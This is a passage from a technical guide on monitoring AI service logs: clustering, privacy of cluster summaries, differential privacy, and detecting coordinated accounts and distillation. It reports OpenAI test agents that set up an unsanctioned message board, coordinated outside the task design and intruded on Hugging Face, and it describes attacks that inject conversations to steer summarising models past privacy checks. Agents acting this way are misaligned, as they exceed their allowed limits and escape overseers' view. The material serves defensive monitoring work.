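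Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices, assuming an average length of 1,000 tokens. Extracting the facets accounted for $45 of this, because a model has to read every conversation. At the same rate, the operator of the invented service would pay about $49 a day for a sample of 100,000 conversations and $4,900 a day for all 10 million.

### Abuse, launches, elections and classifier errors

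For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a cluster back to its accounts.

In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and banned them. Staff also banned a group of accounts that used the same complex prompt structure for sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues note that several of these groups used formats that a search for matching text would have missed. They don't say how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so an operator can't use these examples to estimate a false-alarm rate.

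Anthropic also ran Clio around scheduled events that it expected to bring trouble. After launching computer use in October 2024, it clustered conversations in which Claude had operated a computer, and used the results to refine its safeguards. Before the US elections that year, it clustered conversations related to American politics. Most of the activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

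Clio can also help find errors in existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each of 500,000 randomly sampled conversations was, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71), and where they disagreed, one of them was probably wrong.

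The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for résumé help, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, they flagged only 31% of conversations. This comparison relies on the model's ratings, which had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 200 conversations. The comparison can't reveal a problem that both the model and the classifiers miss.

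### What operators have reported since

Later publications mainly describe how people use AI systems. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. A program sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters, without anyone looking at an image or an individual prompt. Some clusters were short-lived trends, such as pictures of the user crying with celebrities in a convenience store at night.

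Staff selected the clusters about viral trends by looking for those that matched trends they already knew from the press and social media. This confirms that clustering can pick up real trends, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar trends the staff would have recognised. The study also treats its 90 days as a single period and does not measure growth.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes how several other companies analyse their traffic. Microsoft clusters summaries of health conversations much as Clio does. OpenAI uses five classifiers with up to 333 fixed labels each, and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Fixed labels make results easier to compare over time, but a new kind of activity won't have its own label.

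Anthropic has renamed its system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026 it presented a pilot in which outside researchers could use the system to study Claude conversations, and published the resulting cluster summaries.

### How re-clustering can create a surge

Clio's interface can colour clusters by growth rate and show how their makeup has changed over time. An operator who wants an alarm for such changes has to make sure that the clusters mean the same thing in the periods being compared. Clustering each day's conversations separately can make a cluster appear to grow even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

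Suppose the invented service has three groups of conversations in a sample, and one coordinate of the embedding separates them:

| Subject | Position | Conversations per day |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping habits | 0 | 1,000 |
| Sleeping pills | 5 | 400 |
| Buying medicines online | 10 | 1,000 |

The operator runs k-means with two clusters. On Monday it groups the conversations about pills with those about sleeping habits. The average position of these 1,400 conversations is $400 \times 5 / 1{,}400 \approx 1.4$, and the other centre is at 10. The conversations about pills are 3.6 from the first centre and 5 from the second, so they stay in the first cluster and the algorithm stops.

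On Tuesday the service receives the same mix, but k-means starts from different random centres and groups the pills with buying medicines. The centres are now at 0 and about 8.6. The pills are 5 away from the first centre and 3.6 from the second, so this grouping is stable too. Both groupings are equally good by the measure that k-means minimises.

The cluster about buying medicines online has grown from 1,000 conversations to 1,400, which looks like a rise of more than 12 standard deviations for a count of that size. The cluster's new description may make the rise look worse, because roughly 14 of the 50 summaries given to the naming model will now be about sleeping pills.

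Such changes are likely in practice. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations form a continuum rather than separate groups, so k-means has to draw boundaries where there is no natural gap. A change in other traffic can also move the boundaries, even if the algorithm always starts from the same centres.

### Turning clusters into an anomaly detector

The simplest solution is to keep the centres fixed. The operator places them once, using conversations from a normal period, and assigns every later conversation to the nearest centre. The operator can then plot each cluster's daily count on a control chart. With Monday's centres, the Tuesday counts in the example would again be 1,400 and 1,000.

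If the operator prefers new clusters for each period, the program can assign the previous period's stored embeddings to the new centres and recount both periods. With Tuesday's centres, Monday's counts become 1,000 and 1,400, and the surge disappears. Matching old and new clusters by name is less reliable, because a model can describe the same conversations in different words or give two different groups similar names. Either method requires the same summarising and embedding models in both periods.

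A growth rate also needs a margin of error. If a cluster contains $a$ conversations in one period and $b$ in the next, and the samples are equally large, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

$$\frac{b}{a}\,\exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}\right)$$

| Before | After | Measured growth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100% | −6% to 327% |
| 100 | 150 | 50% | 16% to 93% |
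| 1,000 | 1,300 | 30% | 20% to 41% |

A map coloured by growth rate would draw attention to the smallest cluster, where the evidence of change is weakest. The operator should therefore rank clusters by how clearly their growth exceeds chance, and control the false discovery rate as with any large set of charts. The formula assumes independent conversations, so clusters dominated by a few heavy users need wider intervals.

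A drawback of fixed centres is that the program assigns every new kind of conversation to an old cluster. Two hundred conversations about a new scam might join a cluster of 5,000 about writing emails and enlarge it by only 4%. To catch them, the operator can measure how far each conversation is from its nearest centre and flag those beyond a limit. The limit could be the distance that 1% of normal conversations exceed, measured on conversations that the algorithm did not use to place the centres.

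In a daily sample of 100,000, about 1,000 conversations would normally lie beyond this limit. If all 200 conversations about the scam also lay beyond it, the count would rise to 1,200, which is more than six standard deviations above normal. If they closely resembled ordinary emails, they would stay within the limit and the count would not change.

The program can then cluster only the distant conversations to check whether some belong together. It will nearly always find groups, since k-means produces as many as the operator requests, so the operator should find a candidate group in one day's data and test it on the next day's, as with the learning detectors.

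Such a test might start by counting how many of 100,000 stored baseline conversations lie within a set distance of the new centre. If none do, the normal rate is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. At that rate, chance would produce 10 or more in the next day's sample only about once in 900 days, so 10 is a reasonable limit for a single candidate. With dozens of candidates a day, the limit should be higher.

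Most new clusters will be harmless. Tucker-Ray and colleagues' clusters include Met Gala outfits and World Cup graphics, and a rule that flags new clusters could flag both whenever those events came around. Somebody still has to read the descriptions and decide which clusters matter. Tamkin and colleagues treat clusters as leads for further investigation, and Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts based on a cluster alone.

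### Minimum cluster sizes

If a cluster contains only three people's conversations, a description of it may identify them. A minimum cluster size makes this less likely, but it also hides small anomalies.

Suppose the operator of the invented service clusters a daily sample of 100,000 conversations and discards clusters of fewer than 50, the minimum that Tucker-Ray and colleagues used. The sample contains 1 in 100 conversations, so an activity must normally occur in about 5,000 conversations a day to appear. The program would discard the usual 10 cases of the unwanted behaviour in the sample, even if they doubled to 20. The behaviour would have to become about five times as common before anyone saw a cluster.

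Combining a week of samples would raise the number of cases to about 140 after the doubling, but the operator would have to wait a week. The program would also need to create enough clusters for the behaviour to have its own. If the average cluster contained 700 conversations, k-means would probably group those 140 with similar conversations. This limit applies even without a minimum cluster size. Tamkin and colleagues keep the number of clusters secret because people could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

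Requiring each cluster to include a minimum number of accounts hides heavy activity by a small group. Suppose 40 accounts hold 3,000 conversations a day about the same fraud. A minimum of 50 accounts would remove their cluster from the results, even if the operator clustered all 10 million conversations.

An operator can reduce the conflict by calculating growth rates for every cluster but showing most staff only the large ones. If a small cluster grows sharply, the program can alert a few authorised people and show the cluster's description only to them. Anthropic's safety runs follow a similar principle. The privacy of people in small clusters then depends on how well the operator controls access.

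### Private details in cluster summaries

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how easily cluster summaries reveal personal details. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted distinctive strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of them. A program clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that included at least one.

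Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and had a program remove anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or planted string. No planted strings remained, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The 22 missing clusters had contained about 7% of the planted strings, so they probably held a similarly small share of the conversations. A minimum cluster size can therefore remove many kinds of activity while leaving most conversations visible.

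The test made zero leaks easier to achieve, because the program already had the patterns of the strings it had to remove. Mehta did not test the two protections separately. The test also covers only summaries that quote users directly, whereas Clio's models write new descriptions from summaries that should already omit private details.

Annamalai and colleagues tested that kind of system against an attack. They built a local copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 public conversations and one artificial medical conversation, the target. The attacker knew the age, gender and one symptom of the person who wrote the target conversation, and wanted to learn their disease. The attacker added other conversations to try to share a cluster with the target and influence the models that wrote the summaries. The researchers repeated the test for 100 targets and four families of language models.

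When the copy used Qwen models, the attacker could name a disease for 65% of the targets, and 98% of those answers were right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had designed Clio's instructions, the attacker could name a disease for only 17% of the targets but was right every time. Guessing from age, gender and symptom alone gave the right disease for 22% of all targets.

The attack became less effective as the number of conversations grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms and the copy used Claude, the share of targets whose disease leaked fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. To attack a random sample from a large service, the attacker would also have to add far more conversations, since most of them would not be sampled.

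Annamalai and colleagues had models apply Clio's final privacy check to 163 cluster summaries that had revealed a disease, and the models flagged none of them. More than half received the best possible privacy rating, often because they contained no names or addresses. The minimum cluster size didn't stop the attack either, because the attacker's own conversations counted towards it.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. For its 2026 pilot, it commissioned an outside audit, whose testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker who adds conversations and then reads the published summaries. Nobody has reported such an attack on the live system, but the test of this attack shows that several layers of instructions to a model can fail together.

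The same weakness might let people disguise abuse by influencing how a cluster is described. In one version of the attack, the summaries looked like harmless research questions but still revealed the disease. Reviewers therefore shouldn't dismiss a fast-growing cluster because of its name alone.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system from Google whose privacy doesn't depend on a model following instructions. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation. A randomised program $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $E$,

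$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

When $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, including a conversation can make any result at most about 4% more likely. When $\varepsilon$ is 5, it can make a result up to 148 times as likely, so the privacy guarantee is much weaker.

Urania adds random noise when it places the cluster centres and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster. It skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the description from the most frequent keywords. This second model is never given the conversations, so it can't copy from them or follow instructions hidden in them.

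The protection removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of conversations and measured how many of the simplified version's topics Urania also captured. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the amounts allotted to the different steps.

| Total $\varepsilon$ | Topics captured |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
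| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the noisy clustering, which places some centres so far from the data that no conversations are assigned to them. They could not determine which topics were lost. Language models preferred Urania's summaries to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but we can conclude little from this preference because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 in a separate rating.

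Annamalai and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Urania, tested their attack on Urania with even weaker privacy settings. At an $\varepsilon$ of 25, the attacker's confident answers were right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models. At 50, they were right 58% to 100% of the time. The noise sometimes puts an unrelated disease into a summary, which makes the attacker's answers less reliable.

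Google's study of image conversations used Urania with a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.04, far stricter than any setting in the original tests, and still produced about 800 usable clusters. Random sampling makes a small $\varepsilon$ easier to reach, because any given conversation was probably not in the sample. Tucker-Ray and colleagues don't report how many topics the noise removed, but they say the noise kept them from precisely comparing how people worded their prompts.

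For monitoring, the noise on the counts matters much less than the noise on the clustering. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for the counts, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 conversations, while a count of 100 already varies by about 10. An operator could place fixed centres using public conversations, which would need no protection, and add noise only to the daily counts. The resulting charts would be almost as sensitive as ordinary ones, but would track only known kinds of use.

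Another reason Urania has trouble with new activity is that its keyword list may lack a suitable word. The description of a new scam, for example, might then mention only email and finance. Liu and colleagues consider it an open problem to update the keywords and clusters as conversations arrive.

The guarantee also covers a single conversation, not everything a person has written. Publishing new counts every day doesn't weaken the protection of any one conversation, because each conversation occurs on only one day. But for someone who has one conversation a day, 30 daily releases with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 each can add up to an $\varepsilon$ of 30.

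## Detecting coordinated accounts and agents

A cluster of 10,000 similar requests may come from 10,000 people or from one person with 10,000 accounts, and the summaries may be the same in both cases. An operator has to compare the accounts behind the requests to tell the two cases apart, as Anthropic's staff did when Clio found a cluster of search-engine keywords.

### Why checks on single accounts fail

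Suppose an organisation wants 500,000 answers a day from the invented service, all about correcting database queries. The operator reviews any account that holds more than 200 conversations a day, so the organisation opens 10,000 accounts and holds 50 conversations a day through each. The average account holds 5, but 50 is not unusual for a programmer, and a judge model would find nothing wrong with any of the requests. Each account stays well below the limit, but together they produce 5% of all traffic.

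A limit of 40 would catch these accounts along with many programmers, and the organisation could avoid it by opening 20,000 accounts that hold 25 conversations each. Statistics computed across accounts are harder to avoid, because 5% of the service's traffic is still about correcting database queries however many accounts share the work.

### Prompts, timing and shared details

Once software has grouped paraphrases together, the operator can start by counting how many accounts send each prompt and checking how evenly they use it. When a prompt spreads among ordinary people, most try it once or twice and a few use it constantly. If thousands of accounts each send it about 50 times a day, a program is probably dividing the work among them.

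Timing provides separate evidence of coordination. If two unrelated accounts are each active in 50 random minutes of a day, they share fewer than two of those minutes on average. Even among 2 million such accounts, which form 2 trillion pairs, a pair would almost never share 20 minutes by chance. But people's activity isn't spread randomly over the day. If all the accounts were active only during the same eight working hours, several thousand pairs a day would share 20 minutes by chance. The operator should therefore compare accounts with others that are active at similar hours.

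Checking 2 trillion pairs is also too slow. Starting with accounts that have something else in common, such as a prompt, is more practical, because 10,000 accounts form only 50 million pairs.

Accounts may also share a payment card, a network address or a creation date. A rare detail is stronger evidence than a common one. If 4,000 of the service's accounts use one university's network, a random account has a 1 in 500 chance of being among them. For a card that 40 accounts use, the chance is 1 in 50,000.

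### Entropy of topics

Entropy measures how evenly traffic is spread over topics. If topic $i$ receives a share $p_i$ of the conversations, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is zero when every conversation is about the same topic, and highest when all topics are equally common.

Suppose the operator sorts conversations into 1,000 topics, each with 0.1% of normal traffic. The entropy is then $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 9.97$ bits. When 5% of traffic moves to one narrow task, the topic that contains it grows to 5.095%, and each of the other 999 shrinks to 0.095%. The entropy becomes

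$$-0.05095\log_2 0.05095 - 999 \times 0.00095\log_2 0.00095 \approx 0.22 + 9.53 = 9.75$$

The fall of 0.22 bits has the same effect on entropy as reducing 1,000 equally common topics to 859. In a random sample of 100,000 conversations, chance alone changes the entropy by about 0.0003 bits. Day-to-day changes in what people ask about will be larger than that, so the operator needs a baseline of ordinary days.

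One entropy chart can reveal a large concentration of traffic even if the operator doesn't know which topic to watch, but it is much less sensitive to small concentrations. A campaign of 10,000 conversations a day, or 0.1% of traffic, lowers the entropy by only 0.0006 bits, even though it doubles the size of its topic. In the sample, that topic's own count would rise from 100 to 200, an increase of ten standard deviations.

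A football tournament also lowers the entropy of topics. To distinguish it from coordinated activity, the operator can compute the entropy of the accounts within the topic that grew. If 10,000 accounts contribute equally, this entropy is 13.3 bits, the maximum for that number of accounts. If 1% of them produce half the conversations, as might happen with ordinary users, it is about 11.0 bits.

### MIDAS and sudden bursts between pairs

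*MIDAS* (2019) introduced an algorithm of the same name for finding sudden bursts of activity between two entities. The algorithm treats a log as a graph in which each entity is a node and each event is an edge from one node to another. Its developers built it for network traffic, where an edge is a connection between two computers. Thousands of connections between the same two computers within a minute may be an attempt to overload one of them.

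MIDAS divides time into equal periods, such as hours. For a pair of nodes $u$ and $v$, let $a_{uv}$ be the number of events in the current period, $s_{uv}$ the total number so far, and $t$ the number of periods so far. If the pair's average rate has not changed, the current period should contain about $m = s_{uv}/t$ events. Bhatia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection in Edge Streams*, give the score as

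$$\text{score} = \frac{(a_{uv} - m)^2}{m\,(1 - 1/t)}$$

This is a chi-squared statistic. If each event was equally likely to fall in any period, it equals the square of the number of standard deviations between the actual and expected counts.

Suppose a pair had 10 events in each of the first nine hours and has 55 in the tenth. The total is 145, the expected count is 14.5 and the score is about 126, which corresponds to more than 11 standard deviations. With 15 events in the tenth hour, the score would be 2.1.

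MIDAS avoids storing two numbers for every pair by keeping the totals in one Count-Min sketch and the current counts in another, which it clears at the end of each period. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of pairs. Bhatia and colleagues used sketches with 2 rows and 1,024 columns in their experiments, so the two sketches take about 16 kilobytes with 4-byte counters.

The invented service would need larger grids. It has about 417,000 tool calls an hour. With 1,024 columns, an hourly count could be too high by about 1,100, which would hide a burst of 55. With the 271,829 columns from the earlier Count-Min example, the error is about 4. Two grids of that width, with six rows each, take 13 MB.

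### The false-positive guarantee

The operator chooses a false-positive probability $\epsilon$, and the program allows for the sketch's error before it compares the score with a threshold. If $\nu$ is the sketch's error as a fraction of the $N_t$ events in the current period, the program subtracts $\nu N_t$ from the estimated current count and recomputes the score as $\tilde{X}^2$. Bhatia and colleagues prove that

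$$P\left(\tilde{X}^2 > \chi^2_{1-\epsilon/2}(1)\right) < \epsilon$$

where $\chi^2_{1-\epsilon/2}(1)$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom stays below with probability $1-\epsilon/2$. Half of $\epsilon$ covers ordinary variation in the count, and the other half covers the chance that the sketch's error exceeds its bound. For $\epsilon = 1\%$, the threshold is 7.88.

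The guarantee applies to each score separately. MIDAS scores every event, so with 10 million events a day, a 1% probability allows up to 100,000 false positives a day.

The proof also assumes that the score follows a chi-squared distribution, which is a poor approximation for rare pairs. If a pair appears for the first time in hour 100, the expected count is 0.01, and a single event gives a score of 99 before any sketch error. An AI service gains new accounts all the time, so its operator would also need to set a minimum number of events.

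### Variants and tests of MIDAS

A variant called MIDAS-R also scores each node, using all the events that involve it, and takes the highest of the three scores. This catches a node that suddenly contacts many others. MIDAS-R also reduces the current counts by a fixed factor after each period instead of clearing them, so a burst spread over several periods still adds up.

Another variant, MIDAS-F, is meant to keep a long burst from raising the average with which later counts are compared. If a pair's score is above a threshold at the end of a period, MIDAS-F adds the pair's previous average to the total instead of the actual count. As a result, a customer whose traffic permanently becomes ten times as large could keep setting off alarms until someone resets the average.

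Bhatia and colleagues tested the variants on three network datasets with known attacks. The table gives the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack event scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

| Data | Best earlier method | MIDAS | MIDAS-R | MIDAS-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, network intrusions | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| CTU-13, botnets | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
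| UNSW-NB15, real traffic with synthetic attacks | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

MIDAS and MIDAS-R beat the earlier methods on all three, but the protected baseline helped on only two. ROC-AUC doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would get at a usable threshold.

### Adapting MIDAS to AI logs

Network logs record two computers for every connection, but an AI log may contain only an account and a model. Because most accounts use the same few models, a graph of accounts and models would show little more than a count of each account's activity. The operator has to choose more informative nodes, such as payment cards, networks, prompt clusters, or the websites and files that agents use. For example, an edge from a payment card to a prompt cluster combines the activity of all the accounts that pay with that card.

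In the database-query campaign, each account sends only about two requests an hour, so no single account's traffic to a prompt cluster shows much of a burst. But the cluster's total traffic rises from about 420 requests an hour to 21,000, and MIDAS-R's node scores would detect this increase.

Bhatia and colleagues tried detecting anomalies in graphs built from text. One graph, made from 2.6 million tweets about security, linked entities that appeared in the same tweet. *Streaming Anomaly Detection* (Bhatia, 2022) reports that the anomalies corresponded to major security-related events. The tweets had already passed a keyword filter, so detecting anomalies in ordinary conversations would probably be harder.

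Daily cycles are another obstacle, because MIDAS compares each hour with the average of all earlier hours. A busy customer who works only in the daytime would get a high score every morning. The operator could instead compare each hour with the same hour on earlier days. Bhatia's thesis also presents MStream, which scores records with many categorical and numeric fields, and MemStream, which adapts to drift. Either might suit AI logs better than a method that uses a plain graph, but like MIDAS, they were tested outside AI services.

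Even with these changes, MIDAS would detect only sudden activity. An organisation that adds accounts gradually over several months may never cause a burst.

### Anthropic's distillation disclosures

Anthropic disclosed 16 million exchanges in February 2026. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese AI laboratories. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and AI companies often do it legitimately with their own models.

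Anthropic names signals similar to the statistics above. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. Prompts across the campaigns had repetitive structures and concentrated on a few capabilities, such as programming and tool use. The MiniMax campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

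Moonshot's use of several types of account also made detection harder. So did a proxy network (a business that resells access) that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This mixing makes each account look more ordinary but doesn't reduce the total number of distillation requests across the service.

Later accusations involve similar volumes. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic linked Alibaba to 25,000 accounts, which had 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which many ordinary customers presumably exceed.

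In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Such requests come from real people with varied questions, so repeated prompts and topic entropy would be much less useful for detecting this traffic. Account, payment and network details would still provide evidence.

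Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic attributes the February campaigns mainly through network addresses and request metadata, but it has not published those records, the rules that linked the accounts, or the number of legitimate accounts that matched those rules. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's requests for comment, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. Just Security reports that OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had harvested answers from OpenAI's models. This makes the general accusation against DeepSeek more plausible but does not confirm Anthropic's figures.

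### OpenAI's test agents in July 2026

AI agents can also coordinate without anyone directing them to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Operators of deployed agents could face the same monitoring problem.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. On 8 July, one of them started a message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had exchanged over 1,000 messages. Posting peaked on 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages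 and files, an average of roughly 60 each. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

These figures are approximate. METR says that its data omit a small part of the communication and that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

OpenAI's technical report describes what its staff noticed before and after the attack:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|
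| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board |
| 27 June | An alert about scans of the internal network led responders to a test whose agents were using a message board; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity caused an outage, and an alert led to an investigation |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual identity-related requests to internal systems |
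| 20 July | Staff found evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

The 19 July alert came 11 days after the first message on the new board and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the board or recognise the communication's significance.

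Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company used a language model to sort security records and found the intrusion by correlating separate signals.

Counting the agents that read or answer something another agent wrote might have drawn attention sooner. For agents that should work alone, the normal number is close to zero, so 50 within a few hours would be a clear change. Nobody has published a test of an alarm based on this count on the July data. It would require logs that identify each agent, but until early July many of OpenAI's test runs shared one login for the service that hosted the board.

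The agents' discussion was also concentrated on one kind of task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board. Counting messages by task would have shown that the agents communicating were mostly stuck on the same kind of problem.

### Classrooms, companies and other look-alikes

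Thirty pupils may open accounts on the same morning, from the same school network, and paste in their teacher's prompt within five minutes. They share nearly every sign of a coordinated campaign. Other legitimate groups share some of these signs:

| Group | Resembles a campaign in | Often differs in |
|---|---|---|
| A class | Prompt, timing, network, new accounts | Activity that ends with the lesson |
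| One company's automated jobs | Prompt structure, timing, payment | A customer who openly identifies itself |
| People who copy a popular prompt | Wording, sudden growth | Unrelated payment details and older accounts |
| Agents designed to cooperate | Frequent messages, common subjects | An assigned task and an approved channel |

Requiring several signals can remove most false flags, but it helps less when the signals tend to flag the same legitimate accounts. Suppose one signal flags 90% of the 10,000 accounts in the database-query campaign and 1% of the service's other 1.99 million accounts. It flags 9,000 campaign accounts and 19,900 others, so only 31% of its flags are correct. If the operator also requires a second, independent signal with the same error rates, about 8,100 campaign accounts and 200 others remain flagged, and 98% of the flags are correct.

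But the signals aren't independent for pupils in the same class. If 200 classes of 30 use the service that day and every pupil shows both signals, the rule also flags those 6,000 pupils, and the share of correct flags falls to about 57%.

The operator can reduce this harm by reviewing each group as a single case. The 6,000 pupils form 200 groups, which is few enough for people to examine. A reviewer can read a few conversations from each group, check whether the activity stopped after the lesson, and look for signs of concealment, such as new accounts that immediately take over the work of banned ones.

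Schools and companies could also register their accounts as one customer with its own baseline. A company's nightly jobs would then trigger an alert only if they departed from that baseline. Providers would need to verify these registrations, because Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations. Anthropic has since strengthened its checks on all three.

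When the evidence is uncertain, the operator can slow a group's requests or ask the group to verify its identity before suspending anyone. Either step would do little harm to a legitimate group, such as a class of students. If the operator suspends accounts, their owners need a way to appeal to a person who reviews each account separately, because an innocent customer may share a network or a resold connection with a campaign.

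## Tracing an alarm to its cause

When a chart raises an alarm, a number has changed, but the cause could lie in the logs, the judge, the users, the model or the servers. It makes sense to start with the cheap checks, because they can rule out explanations before anyone spends days on an expensive one:

1. Check that the logs are complete and that the measuring model still gives the same scores.
2. Compare slices to find where the extra cases are.
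3. Work out how much of the change comes from a new mix of users and how much from the model.
4. Read examples from the slices that changed most.
5. Change the suspected cause and see whether the number changes back.

If people may be coming to harm, the operator can undo the latest update before investigating. Undoing it also tests whether the update caused the alarm, though the test is weak if other things changed on the same day.

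### Logs, measuring models and dates

A logging fault can look like a fault in the model. Suppose a software change stops the servers from recording very short conversations, which make up 30% of the total and never contain the unwanted behaviour. The invented service still records 1,000 cases a day, but from 7 million logged conversations instead of 10 million. The measured rate rises by 43%, although the model's behaviour has not changed. Comparing the log with a separate record, such as billing data, would reveal the missing conversations.

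The operator should also look for duplicate entries and for fields whose meaning has changed, as happened after LinkedIn redesigned its interface. If a judge model produced the number, rescoring a stored set of conversations will show whether the judge has drifted.

A CUSUM chart also gives a rough date for the change, usually the last time the sum was at zero. In the earlier seven-day example, that was before the first day, but the sum fell to 0.1 after the second day, so the change could easily have begun on the third. The operator can compare these dates with the record of updates. If three updates went out that week, the operator can't tell from the date alone which one caused the change.

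### Slices and risk ratios

A low overall rate can hide a serious problem in one slice. Amazon reported that after its DynamoDB database failed in 2015, engineers put off the remaining repairs because the overall error rate had fallen to around 0.2%. They realised too late that some customers had much higher error rates.

To find such slices, the operator can compute a risk ratio, a measure from epidemiology. It divides the rate inside a slice by the rate everywhere else. If a slice contains $a$ cases and $b$ other conversations, and the rest of the traffic contains $c$ cases and $d$ other conversations, then

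$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

The calculation also works with shares, such as the Nerdy setting's 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of the two mention rates is

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

This ratio counts mentions, so a response that uses the word "goblin" five times counts five times. A risk ratio would count that response once, and could be lower if Nerdy responses tended to repeat the word.

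Some searches compare a slice's rate with the overall rate instead of with the rate in the rest of the traffic. *Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries* (2018) gives the example of an app version in which 20% of records are unusual, compared with 2% overall. For the Nerdy setting, this ratio is only 26.7, because the overall rate includes the Nerdy responses.

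*MacroBase* (Bailis, Gan and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that searches for such slices automatically. The program labels each record in a stream as ordinary or unusual, then looks for attributes that are common among the unusual records but not among the rest. It can process up to 2 million records a second on one processor core, so a day of the invented service's log entries would take about five seconds.

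MacroBase reports only slices that meet a minimum risk ratio and a minimum support, which is the share of all unusual records that the slice contains. Abuzaid and colleagues (2018), in a longer version of *MacroBase*, give an example from a company that collects driving data. The program could report devices that appear in at least 0.1% of unusual trips and are at least three times as common among unusual trips as among ordinary ones. By default, MacroBase sorts the slices that meet both minimums by how often they occur among the unusual records, not by risk ratio.

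Support matters because small slices often have high ratios by chance. Suppose the operator's judge finds 20 cases in a sample of 100,000 conversations, and the operator compares 1,000 slices that each contain 1% of traffic. The average slice should contain 0.2 cases, but about 17 slices will contain two or more by chance, giving each a risk ratio of at least 11. If the operator requires a slice to contain at least 20% of all cases, or four of the 20, the expected number of these false leads falls to about 0.04. However, this requirement would also exclude a real fault that causes only 10% of the cases.

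### Comparing slices before and after the alarm

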